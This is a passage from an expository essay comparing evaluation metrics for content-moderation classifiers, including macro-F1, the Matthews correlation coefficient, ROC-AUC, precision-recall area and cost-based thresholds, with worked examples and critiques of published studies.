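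Most readers want the F1 of the removed class, which can be estimated from the macro-F1. It equals twice the macro-F1 minus the kept-class F1, and the kept-class F1 is usually about 0.98 at this prevalence. The one-feature logistic regression on Weibo has a macro-F1 of 0.744, so its removed-class F1 would be about 0.51. The estimate is too low for a classifier that flags far too many posts, because its kept-class F1 is well below 0.98. For S at a threshold of 1.1, the kept-class F1 is only 0.93, and the estimate is 0.22 when the actual removed-class F1 is 0.28.

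If the paper also reports accuracy, no guess is necessary. Let $e$ be the share of wrong decisions (one minus accuracy), and let $s$ be the share of posts flagged plus the share removed. From the definition of F1,

$$F_1^{\text{removed}} = 1-\frac{e}{s}, \qquad F_1^{\text{kept}} = 1-\frac{e}{2-s}$$

The average of the two is $M = 1 - e/\big(s(2-s)\big)$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{e}{1-M}}$$

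and $1 - e/s$ is then the F1 of the rarer class. *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) has a results table on which to try this, because it lists accuracy, the F1 of the polarised class and macro-F1 for each language. For Hausa, accuracy is 0.931 and macro-F1 is 0.817. The formula gives 0.673 for the rarer class, and the table has 0.672. For Khmer, the table has an F1 of 0.961 for polarised posts but a macro-F1 of only 0.711. Polarised posts are the majority there, and the F1 of the rarer, non-polarised class is only 0.46.

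### Two formulas, and a third quantity

All of this assumes that macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 values and not its namesake, the F1 of averaged precision and recall (the "F1 of averages" for short). For S at a threshold of 1.1, the first formula gave 0.60 and the second 0.69. The ingredients show where the difference comes from:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.164 | 0.863 | 0.276 |
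| Kept | 0.995 | 0.864 | 0.925 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.864 | 0.601 |

Only about one in six of S's flags is correct at this threshold, so the harmonic mean of precision and recall within the removed class is low. If we average precision and recall over the classes first, the near-perfect precision on kept posts offsets most of the low precision on removed posts before we take the harmonic mean.

Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than the average of F1s, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. With two classes, this happens when the classifier flags exactly as many posts as moderators removed. At a threshold of 2.2, S flags 285 posts, compared with the 300 that moderators removed, and the two formulas give scores about 0.0001 apart.

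Opitz and Burst's most extreme example has 100 correct decisions on each class and 10,000 errors. If all the errors are wrong flags, the average of F1s is 0.02 and the F1 of averages is 0.50. If half are wrong flags and half are misses, both formulas give 0.02. They also ran random guessers on 1,000 random datasets with a 95 to 5 split between the classes. The luckiest guesser scored about 0.41 with the average of F1s and about 0.56 with the F1 of averages. Opitz and Burst recommend the average of F1s because researchers usually use macro-F1 to give rare classes equal weight.

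*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* quotes a SemEval-2023 team that trained and validated its system with one formula for macro-F1 and learned too late that the organisers were using the other, the F1 of averages. When a paper reports macro-averaged precision and recall alongside macro-F1, readers can check which formula it used. If macro-F1 equals the harmonic mean of the other two numbers, it is almost certainly the F1 of averages.

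Macro-F1 over several harm categories is not comparable with two-class macro-F1, even when both are averages of per-class F1s. GermEval's sub-task on violence has five classes of violent content and a sixth class, "nothing", which covers 96.8 per cent of the training tweets. At those proportions, a program that always answers "nothing" gets a macro-F1 of about 0.16, because five of the six F1 values are zero. Steigerwald and colleagues won this sub-task with 0.548, which is a strong result for that task. In a two-class task with few removals, the same score would be barely better than that of a program that flags nothing.

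With many classes, the score can also depend heavily on very few posts. Only 27 of the roughly 16,400 training tweets for this sub-task glorify violence. If the test set of 4,108 tweets has the same proportions, it contains about seven of them, and those seven determine a sixth of the score. Finding four instead of three could raise the system's macro-F1 by nearly 0.02.

### Objections and replies

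Weighting the two classes equally doesn't reflect anyone's stated view of how bad each kind of error is. For S at 2.2, finding one more removed post counted as much as avoiding about 2.8 wrong flags. No platform asked for that ratio, and it changes with the classifier. For S at 1.1, it is about 4.7.

An example from *Balanced Accuracy* shows how much depends on the rate. Two automatic judges look for rule violations in 1,000 answers from language models, of which 83 are violations. Judge A finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. Macro-F1 is higher for B, at 0.71 against 0.68. Balanced accuracy is higher for A, at 0.81 against 0.75. It is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of harmless answers left unflagged). A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each additional violation.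 At that point, macro-F1 rises only if each additional violation found brings fewer than about three false alarms. For balanced accuracy the limit is eleven, because there are eleven harmless answers for every violation.

The paper calls B the wrong choice, but its purpose is to compare how often different language models break rules. A moderation team that has to read every flag might well prefer B. The best reply to the objection is that macro-F1 is a default for when nobody has stated how many wrong flags are acceptable for each removed post found, and that the other defaults are more extreme. Finding one more removed post offsets one wrong flag under accuracy, and 32 under balanced accuracy at 3 per cent prevalence.

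Another objection is that macro-F1 changes with prevalence. Defenders can accept this. On a platform with fewer offending posts, a larger share of the flags a moderator reviews are mistaken, and a score of decisions ought to fall when that happens. The score becomes misleading when someone assumes it will hold on a test set with a different prevalence.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* describes a remedy, prevalence calibration, which rescales the confusion matrix to make all classes equally large before computing the score. This makes results comparable across datasets, but it removes much of the reason for using macro-F1, because the calibrated score describes decisions on a platform where moderators remove half of all posts. In the worked example, classifier K has the higher macro-F1 at the actual prevalence of 3 per cent, but calibration would put S ahead.

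The remaining objection is that macro-F1 mixes the quality of the model with the choice of its threshold. This is hardly a fault for a platform about to switch on a finished system, since its users will experience both together. The objection is much stronger when a researcher publishes a model for others to use. Anyone who adopts the model can easily change the threshold but can't change the ranking without retraining, so a low macro-F1 at a badly chosen threshold is little guide to the performance they would get.

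### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Macro-F1 has a rival for the same job. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, one recording what the moderators did and the other what the classifier did:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

MCC is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 if every decision is wrong. Random flagging scores about 0 at any prevalence and with any number of flags, which makes MCC easier to interpret than macro-F1. But if a program flags nothing, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so MCC is undefined, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes.

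On the worked example, MCC agrees with macro-F1. K scores 0.57 at its corner and S scores 0.50 at its best threshold.

Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue most forcefully for MCC, in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. They object that ROC-AUC includes the quarter of the plot where the true positive rate is below 0.5 and the false positive rate is above 0.5, a region of useless classifiers. This is a weak argument against comparing areas, because any curve that reaches a true positive rate of 0.5 by a false positive rate of 0.5 covers that quarter completely. The quarter therefore adds the same 0.25 to the area of every decent classifier.

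Their other argument is better. ROC-AUC says nothing about precision, or about its counterpart for kept posts, the share of unflagged posts that moderators also left up. A high MCC guarantees that both of these are high, along with the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The reason is that MCC, when positive, equals

$$\sqrt{(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)(\text{precision}+\text{NPV}-1)}$$

where TNR is the true negative rate and NPV is that counterpart of precision. If any one of the four is low, the product is low too. For S at 1.1, the first bracket is a healthy 0.73, but the poor precision pulls the second down to 0.16, and MCC is 0.34.

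Chicco and Jurman add that a high MCC, such as 0.9, always comes with a high ROC-AUC, but not the other way round. That is correct, but classifiers for rare classes seldom get near 0.9. The guarantee doesn't hold at the values in the worked example, where K's MCC is 0.57 but the lower limit on ROC-AUC at its corner was 0.45.

To show the danger of relying on ROC-AUC, they trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) on the health records of three groups of patients. The average ROC-AUCs were 0.78, 0.88 and 0.66, while the MCCs were all between 0.12 and 0.15. They conclude that ROC-AUC overstated the models' performance. But they computed every MCC at a threshold of 0.5, so the comparison doesn't show whether the low values come from poor rankings or only from a bad cutoff.

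A fixed threshold also makes MCC less reliable for choosing between models. Canay (2026), in *SoftMCC*, ranked candidate models by seven measures on 18 imbalanced datasets, each split at random twelve times. Rankings by MCC at a threshold of 0.5 changed more from split to split than rankings by SoftMCC, a variant that uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. The difference remained when Canay pooled related datasets. However, the models that SoftMCC picked were no better on the test data.

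Recent work suggests that MCC copes less well with very rare positives than its reputation for handling imbalance implies. Chicco and Jurman themselves show that, for any fixed, imperfect true and false positive rates, MCC approaches zero as prevalence does. When prevalence falls from 3 to 0.7 per cent, the MCC of S at 2.2 falls from 0.50 to 0.31. Hermary and colleagues rescaled MCC to run from 0 to 1 and found that random predictions stayed near 0.5 at every prevalence, as they should. But with 5 per cent positives, the scores of quite different classifiers clustered towards the middle of the scale.

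The more important problem for moderation is that a threshold chosen to maximise MCC can miss most positives when they are rare. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping normal distributions. The threshold with the highest MCC caught 77 per cent of the positives when prevalence was 30 per cent, but 32 per cent when it was 1 per cent. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, tested prevalences from one in a hundred to one in a million. For a model with an ROC-AUC of about 0.90, the best threshold ranged from 0.53 to 0.99 for MCC and from 0.55 to 0.99 for F1. At the extreme, MCC behaves almost exactly like F1, although it is meant to be an improvement.

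Nikolopoulos takes this to mean that maximising MCC ends in a rule that never raises an alarm. Holzmann and Klar's mathematics doesn't go quite that far. If $\gamma$ is the share of posts flagged, MCC can also take the form

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

As removed posts become very rare, nearly all flags fall on kept posts, so $\gamma$ approaches the false positive rate. Prevalence then only multiplies MCC by a factor that shrinks it without changing which threshold is best. With normally distributed classifier scores, the best threshold for MCC therefore approaches a finite limit, while the best threshold for F1 rises without limit. For S, the MCC limit is about 3.8, which is still too high to be much use in practice because the classifier catches only between 5 and 6 per cent of the removed posts there.

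A rising threshold may not be a fault. If a missed post and a wrong flag each do a fixed amount of harm, the threshold on a ranking like S's should rise as removed posts become rarer, because each flag is then more likely to be wrong. Nikolopoulos accepts this but argues that in fields such as bank supervision, a missed event does more harm when such events are rarer. This seems unlikely to hold for moderation, since a threat does its target no more harm when the platform has few other threats.

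Holzmann and Klar propose a modified MCC with an adjustable constant that keeps the best threshold from rising too far. In their simulation at 1 per cent prevalence, the best threshold under one version caught 64 per cent of the positives, compared with 32 per cent under the ordinary MCC. It also flagged about 5.5 per cent of all cases instead of 0.9 per cent, and only about one flag in nine was correct, compared with one in three.

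## The case for judging the ranking: ROC-AUC against the precision-recall curve

Macro-F1 and MCC both need a threshold, and a researcher who publishes a classifier often can't know which threshold its users will choose. One platform may remove only the clearest cases automatically, while another asks moderators to read every doubtful post. This is a reason to compare how classifiers rank posts and leave the threshold to whoever runs the system. People who accept this argument still disagree about whether to summarise the ranking with the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve, which can favour different classifiers.

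### The argument for ROC-AUC

ROC-AUC is the chance that a random removed post scores higher than a random kept one. It has this meaning on every dataset, and readers can interpret it without knowing how common removed posts are.

If a classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same when prevalence changes, its ROC-AUC stays the same too. This matters to outside researchers, who often don't know the prevalence, as with the two readings of the Weibo server's messages.

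Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) showed this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They used the same kind of bell curves as classifier S, with scores for positive cases averaging 0.5, 1 or 1.5 above those for negative cases. Each dataset had 10,000 cases, of which 1, 10 or 50 per cent were positive, and they repeated every combination 1,000 times. Each of the three classifiers had the same typical ROC-AUC at every prevalence, and their order stayed the same, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically with prevalence.

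ROC-AUC also has a long record in research on toxic comments. Ellery Wulczyn, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon used it in 2017 to evaluate classifiers of personal attacks on Wikipedia. A 2018 competition set by Jigsaw, an Alphabet company, ranked entrants by their average ROC-AUC over six kinds of toxicity.

### Average precision and the problem of false alarms

The usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve is average precision. To compute it, we set the threshold at the score of each removed post in turn, note the precision, and take the mean. In the example with ten posts, the precisions at the four removed posts were 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, so average precision is 0.83. (The ROC-AUC of those posts is also 0.83, by coincidence.) HateDay, a benchmark that tests hate speech detectors on tweets from a single day, uses average precision.

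Joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines can greatly overstate the area under it. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positive and 56,164 negative cases, where the only known point has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50. The correct area is 0.031, because precision drops sharply as soon as the classifier has to guess at the remaining cases.

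The average precision of a random ranking roughly equals the prevalence, which here is the share of posts that moderators remove. A score of 0.30 is therefore poor on a balanced test set but good when moderators remove 3 per cent of posts.

The main argument for the precision-recall curve, made by Davis and Goadrich, is that when negative cases greatly outnumber positive ones, a large change in the number of false positives may hardly change the false positive rate, which the ROC curve plots. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, and then on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative ones. At the threshold where it found 500 of the positives, it produced 160 false positives on the balanced data and 1,600 on the imbalanced data. Both results are the same point on the ROC curve,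 but precision falls from about three quarters to about one quarter.

They also tested programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, a class of small regulatory molecules. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest ROC-AUC of the five programs, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC-AUC, 0.772, but nearly twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. Someone who saw only RNAmicro's ROC-AUC might expect it to produce a useful list of genes, but most of the results would be false alarms.

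Two changes that damage S's ranking show how differently the two areas respond. In the first, 97 randomly chosen kept posts (1 per cent of all kept posts) move to the top of the list. In the second, 30 randomly chosen removed posts (10 per cent of all removed posts) move to the bottom.

| | ROC-AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| S as it was | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 97 kept posts moved to the top | 0.93 | 0.28 |
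| 30 removed posts moved to the bottom | 0.85 | 0.46 |

After the first change, a moderator who starts at the top of the ranking reads 97 harmless posts before finding one to remove. Average precision falls by almost half, while ROC-AUC falls by only 0.01. After the second change, a moderator has to read almost the whole ranking to find the last tenth of the offending posts. ROC-AUC falls by 0.09, and average precision falls by 0.07, a much smaller proportional drop than after the first change.

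### Which ranking mistakes each area penalises

Is it the rarity of the positive class that makes average precision the better measure? McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that it isn't. They start by writing both areas in the same form. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen removed post, let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the false positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and let $\gamma(t)$ be the share of all posts that the classifier flags there. Their Theorem 1 is then

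$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{precision-recall area} = 1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\gamma(t)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over removed posts and $\pi$ for prevalence.

In the ten-post example, setting the threshold at each of the four removed posts in turn gives false positive rates of 0, 0, 1/6 and 1/2. Their mean is 1/6, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. To get the area under the precision-recall curve, we divide each rate by the share of posts flagged at that threshold, which is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The results are 0, 0, 0.417 and 0.714, with a mean of 0.283. Multiplying this mean by 0.6, the share of posts that moderators kept, and subtracting the product from 1 also gives 0.83.

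In the second formula, $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$ is the share of all posts that the classifier flags wrongly. Dividing it by $\gamma$ gives the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Prevalence is the same for every classifier on a given test set, so it can't favour one over another by itself. The theorem therefore traces the difference between the two areas to the division by $\gamma$, which makes a false positive count for more when the classifier has flagged few posts.

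Theorem 2 applies this to single mistakes, in which a kept post is ranked directly above a removed one. Swapping the two posts corrects the mistake and puts one more pair in the right order, so it raises ROC-AUC by the same amount wherever the mistake is in the ranking. According to the theorem, average precision rises more when the mistake is nearer the top.

The ten posts contain two mistakes of this kind. The kept post at 0.80 ranks just above the removed post at 0.70, and the kept post at 0.55 ranks just above the removed post at 0.40. Correcting either mistake raises ROC-AUC by 1/24, or 0.042. Correcting the upper one raises average precision by 0.063, while correcting the lower one raises it by 0.024.

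McDermott and colleagues state the theorem for every ranking, which is slightly too strong for average precision. Suppose a removed post is in position $k+1$ and the precision there is $p$. Swapping it with the kept post directly above raises average precision by $p/k$, divided by the total number of removed posts. The gain therefore shrinks further down the list unless precision rises quickly enough to offset the larger $k$, which can happen if the top of the list is very bad. Take eight posts in this order: kept, kept, kept, kept, kept, removed, kept, removed. Moving the first removed post up one place raises average precision from 0.208 to 0.225, while moving the second up one place instead raises it to 0.226.

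For a competent classifier, the theorem holds by a wide margin. S's precision is 0.64 among its top 184 posts and about 0.135 among its top 2,000. Correcting a mistake around position 184 therefore adds about fifty times as much to its average precision as correcting one around 2,000.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between ROC-AUC and the precision-recall area depends on what the classifier is for. They recommend ROC-AUC when its use is unknown, because there is then no reason to prefer correcting one ranking mistake over another. They also recommend it when missed cases are the main danger, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low and corrections at the top of the ranking won't change which cases doctors miss. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't at stake,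 as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

Moderation fits more than one of these descriptions. A system that deletes posts without human review acts only on the highest-ranked posts, and its mistakes silence people who broke no rule. A team looking for threats of violence may care most about posts far down the list. Both can face the same prevalence, so they can't choose between the two areas based on prevalence alone.

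The rarity of removals still matters indirectly. When moderators can read only a fixed number of posts, or when a wrong flag does about as much harm as a missed post, rarer removals push the sensible threshold towards the top of the list, where average precision puts most of its weight. The older advice to use precision-recall measures for rare classes therefore works for many platforms, but not for tasks where the goal is to find nearly every post that should be removed.

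The advice is widespread. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly using language models, and found 424 that said the area under the precision-recall curve was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most frequent mistaken citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who prefer precision-recall curves for highly skewed data but never say that the area under them is the better measure. The area reduces the curve to one number using a fixed weighting of its parts, so readers can no longer see the options at each threshold.

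### Communities with different removal rates

The same emphasis on the top of the list can make average precision unfair to some groups. Suppose a platform has two communities, and the classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated in one of them. Theorem 3 shows that, as removals in that community become rarer, the single correction that would most increase the precision-recall area involves two posts from the other community with probability approaching 1. Calibrated scores are nearly all low in a community with few removals, so few of its posts rank near the top, where corrections increase the area most.

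McDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two groups, in which 5 per cent and 1 per cent of cases were positive. The starting ROC-AUC was about 0.85. In one experiment, they corrected one mistake at each of 50 steps, choosing the one that would most improve the overall measure. In a more realistic experiment, they generated 15 random reshufflings that moved cases by up to three places, kept the best, and repeated this 25 times. They ran both experiments on 20 random datasets.

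Choosing corrections by ROC-AUC improved the two groups together. Choosing them by the precision-recall area improved the group with more positives much faster, and in the reshuffling experiment the ranking within the other group got worse. However, each group had 200 cases in the first experiment and 100 in the second, so the low-prevalence group would have had only about two positives in the first and one in the second.

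Results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many boosted decision tree models on four public datasets from fairness research, looking at sex and race in each. For every model, they computed how much better it ranked the group with more positives than the group with fewer, then tested whether ROC-AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve rose more consistently with that gap. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but where prevalence differed more, the precision-recall area was more closely linked to the gap. Over the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the difference in prevalence and the strength of this effect was 0.905. McDermott and colleagues call the effect mild and name the assumption of perfect calibration as one of the main limitations of Theorem 3.

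For moderation, the groups could be languages, dialects or forums with different rules. A researcher who chooses a model by its average precision over all the groups combined might pick one that works well in the group with the most removals and poorly in the others. Computing average precision separately for each group would show this.

### Comparing datasets and comparing classifiers

Richardson and colleagues also defend ROC-AUC, but their argument is mainly about comparing results from different datasets. They dispute Davis and Goadrich's remark that ROC curves can look overly optimistic when classes are skewed. In their view, skew leaves the ROC curve unchanged, and the curve only looks optimistic next to precision, which falls as positives become rarer.

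Could one correct the precision-recall area for prevalence? Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the value for guessing, dividing by it, and rescaling so that guessing gave zero. None of these made the results comparable, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. S and K show the same thing:

| Prevalence | Guessing | Average precision, S | Average precision, K |
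|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0.7% | 0.007 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Dividing by the value for a random ranking would make S look about twice as good as random on the balanced set and more than forty times as good at 0.7 per cent.

ROC-AUC stays constant when kept posts are added only if the new posts are like the old ones. Richardson and colleagues checked this on predictions of which parts of an antibody bind to its target. When they added random negatives, ROC-AUC didn't change and the precision-recall area fell. Adding only very easy negatives left the precision-recall area unchanged but raised ROC-AUC, as the 10,000 harmless posts did for S.

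Richardson and colleagues accept that the precision-recall curve is highly informative for comparing classifiers on the same dataset. That concession applies to most results tables, including the Weibo one, because they make this kind of comparison.

Researchers who prefer precision-recall measures still give the older reason. *VAE-Inf* (Wu, Han and Yuan, 2026) introduces a method for finding rare cases and uses the precision-recall area as a main measure. Citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, Wu and colleagues consider this area generally more informative under severe imbalance, because a huge number of true negatives keeps ROC-AUC high even when the number of false positives changes a lot.

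Their results on credit card fraud, where 0.17 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, support the practical side of the claim:

| Method | ROC-AUC | Precision-recall area | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReNet | 0.980 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| VAE-Inf | 0.975 | 0.856 | 0.836 |
| DeepSAD | 0.955 | 0.841 | 0.819 |

All three methods flagged the same share of transactions, equal to the prevalence, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the differences in F1. The method with the highest ROC-AUC had the lowest F1, while the area under the precision-recall curve ranked the methods in the same order as F1.

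This is good evidence for anyone who will flag about as many cases as there are positives. It doesn't establish that rarity makes ROC-AUC uninformative, since a bank that wanted to catch nearly every fraud would care about a different part of the list. The precision-recall area can also disagree with F1. Averaged over five rare cancers, PReNet scored slightly higher than DeepSAD on the precision-recall area (0.737 to 0.730) but lower on F1 (0.673 to 0.717). That reversal could be due to chance, since there were only five cancers and results varied widely between them, but S and K show that such a reversal can also have a systematic cause.

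### Both areas prefer S

At 3 per cent prevalence, K has the higher macro-F1 and S the higher ROC-AUC. S also has the higher average precision, 0.53 against 0.37, although average precision gives most weight to the top of the list and so might be expected to rank the two classifiers as macro-F1 does.

To see why, split the removed posts at K's corner, where K has found 45 per cent of them. Average precision is a mean over all removed posts, so we can add up the contributions from each part:

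| | S | K |
|---|---|---|
| First 45% of removed posts | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Remaining 55% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average precision | 0.53 | 0.37 |

About four fifths of S's lead comes from removed posts that K ranks after its corner, and neither classifier would flag most of these at its best threshold. S is also slightly ahead in the first part, because nearly all of its top few dozen posts are removed posts, while K orders its top group at random and has a precision of about 0.74 throughout that group. K leads only in a middle stretch, which happens to contain the best threshold for macro-F1.

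Average precision puts more emphasis on the top of the list, but it still averages over thresholds that a given platform would never use, so judging rankings can still give a different result from judging decisions. David Hand objects that ROC-AUC implies a different trade-off between misses and false alarms for each classifier, which is also an objection to averaging over thresholds nobody chose.

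### Partial ROC-AUC

Partial ROC-AUC is a compromise that measures only the area under the left end of the ROC curve, up to a chosen maximum false positive rate. Like the full ROC-AUC, it does not depend on prevalence, but it excludes thresholds at which the classifier would flag far too many posts. A standard rescaling, the McClish correction, restores the score for random guessing to 0.5.

Richardson and colleagues recommend partial ROC-AUC, limited to false-positive rates below 0.1, for people who care mostly about the highest scores. In their antibody example, a recent model and a simple baseline had ROC-AUCs of 0.89 and 0.87, and precision-recall areas of 0.74 and 0.65. The recent model's lead grew from 0.02 on the full ROC-AUC to 0.07 on the partial one. The full ROC-AUC showed a smaller lead because it also covers a large region where the two models were about equally good.

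The limit matters a great deal. For S and K, we can divide the partial area by its width, which gives the average true positive rate over the range:

| Maximum false positive rate | S | K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

S is still clearly ahead at a limit of 0.1. With 9,700 kept posts, that limit allows up to 970 wrong flags, more than three for every removed post in the dataset. K is ahead only at limits between about 0.007 and 0.014.

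Richardson and colleagues advise changing the limit only by factors of ten, so that papers remain comparable. Their example suggests that 0.1 is often too wide. They imagine a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and say the measure with a limit of 0.1 would suit her. But even if all 100 tests failed, her false positive rate would be only about 0.001. A moderation team can make the same calculation from the number of posts it can read in a day. Once that number is fixed, though, the team could simply compare how many offending posts it would find by reading that many from each classifier's ranking.

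### ROC-AUC from yes-or-no answers

ROC-AUC and the precision-recall curve are meant for classifiers that give each post a score. Some systems, including many built on large language models, only output yes or no. Software will still compute a ROC-AUC from these outputs, but the result describes a single decision rule.

The calculation takes one random removed post and one random kept post. Write TPR and TNR for the true positive and true negative rates. The pair is in the right order if the classifier flags the removed post and not the kept one, which has probability $\text{TPR}\cdot\text{TNR}$. If it flags both or neither, the two posts are tied and the pair counts as half. Adding these up gives

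$$\text{TPR}\cdot\text{TNR}+\tfrac12\,\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{TNR})+\tfrac12\,(1-\text{TPR})\,\text{TNR}=\frac{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}{2}$$

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, gives this proof and warns that the result can mislead. The right-hand side is balanced accuracy. The reported area also depends on how the software treats ties. On one small dataset in the paper, most statistics packages gave an area of 0.604, but one of two Stata commands gave 0.364 because it counted tied pairs as wrong.

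ROC-AUC depends on the threshold if we reduce a classifier's scores to yes-or-no decisions. S has a ROC-AUC of 0.94 when we use its scores. If we keep only its decisions, the value is 0.86 at a threshold of 1.1, 0.74 at 2.2 and 0.66 at 2.68. For K at its corner, the value is still 0.72, because K orders posts at random within its two groups and discarding the scores therefore changes nothing. A table that used scores for one classifier and decisions for another could reverse their order just because of that difference.

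*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), a study of Reddit moderation, shows how this can affect a real comparison. The researchers tested whether small language models, fine-tuned on the decisions of one community's moderators, could do better than much larger general models. They took comments from 15 communities, half of them removed by moderators, and trained on 8,000 comments per community. They gave each model a comment, the comment before it and the community's rules, and the model answered "True" or "False" to whether the comment was undesirable. On balanced test sets, the best small model, Mistral NeMo, agreed with the moderators on 78 per cent of comments on average, while GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned for the task, agreed on 66 per cent.

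Zhan and colleagues knew that a balanced test is unrealistic, so they also tested the two models with 1, 5 and 10 per cent removed comments. They did this for two communities, r/changemyview and r/AskReddit, where the small models had done best and worst, and drew 30 samples for each setting. Their measure was ROC-AUC, which they chose because it is less sensitive to class imbalance:

| Share removed | Mistral NeMo | GPT-4o |
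|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.68 |

They present this as evidence that the small model's advantage survives realistic imbalance. But if the samples differ only in how many removed and kept comments they contain, any model's ROC-AUC should stay the same apart from chance, so repeating the test at three prevalences could hardly have produced a different result.

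They don't say whether they computed these values from scores or from answers, but their other results let us check. On a balanced test set, accuracy is also the mean of the true positive and true negative rates. So if ROC-AUC came from the "True" and "False" answers, it should be close to the balanced accuracy for the same two communities. For GPT-4o, those accuracies were 0.766 and 0.602, with a mean of 0.684. For Mistral NeMo, they were 0.916 and 0.649, with a mean of 0.783. Each mean is within about 0.015 of every value in the table for that model.

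ROC-AUCs based on scores would probably have been higher. If each model had scores that followed bell curves like those of S, its true and false positive rates in the two communities would imply an average ROC-AUC of about 0.84 for Mistral NeMo and 0.76 for GPT-4o. Zhan and colleagues therefore very likely used yes-or-no answers for both models. If so, they treated the two alike, but their figures compare one operating point of each model and don't measure how well either would rank comments.

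On r/changemyview, Mistral NeMo found 94 per cent of removed comments and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of kept ones. GPT-4o was worse on both counts, at 70 and 17 per cent, so how readily each model answers "True" hardly matters for the comparison. On r/AskReddit, Mistral NeMo found more of the removed comments than GPT-4o (59 per cent against 42) but also wrongly flagged more of the kept ones (29 per cent against 22). Some of its higher recall there may come from answering "True" more readily.

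Precision would have shown what imbalance does. Both models' rates on the balanced test for r/changemyview imply these values if the rates stay the same:

| Share removed | Precision, Mistral NeMo | Precision, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned model keeps its lead at every prevalence. But if moderators removed 1 per cent of comments, about eleven of every twelve comments the model flagged would be ones they had left up, even in the community where it performs best.

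## The case for counting the cost of errors

The harm from so many wrong flags depends on what happens to flagged posts, which macro-F1 and ROC-AUC don't take into account. If the posts only go into a review queue, a moderator spends a few seconds reading each wrongly flagged one, and the system may be well worth having. If the system deletes flagged posts, it removes some that should have stayed up.

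Some researchers conclude that a measure should be judged by the decisions it leads to. They compare classifiers by the total cost of their errors, which requires assigning a cost to each kind of error.

### Two costs and the best threshold

A classifier can cause harm both by missing posts that should be removed and by flagging posts that should stay up. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) gives examples of both. Missed hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people can worsen discrimination and even lead to violence, while wrongly flagging African-American English can silence its speakers and prevent counter-speech.

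How much harm each type of error does also depends on who acts on the flags. Someone who uses a censorship classifier to save Weibo posts before they disappear permanently loses each post it misses, but when it flags a post wrongly, she only saves an unnecessary copy.

Call the two costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{flag}}$. For $n$ posts with prevalence $\pi$, the expected cost at threshold $t$ is

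$$\text{cost}(t) = C_{\text{flag}}\,(1-\pi)\,n\,\text{FPR}(t) + C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi\,n\,\big(1-\text{TPR}(t)\big)$$

If scores are calibrated, we can find the cheapest threshold by looking at a single post. Suppose the post has probability $p$ of belonging to the removed class. Flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{flag}}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is at least as cheap when

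$$p \;\ge\; \frac{C_{\text{flag}}}{C_{\text{flag}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

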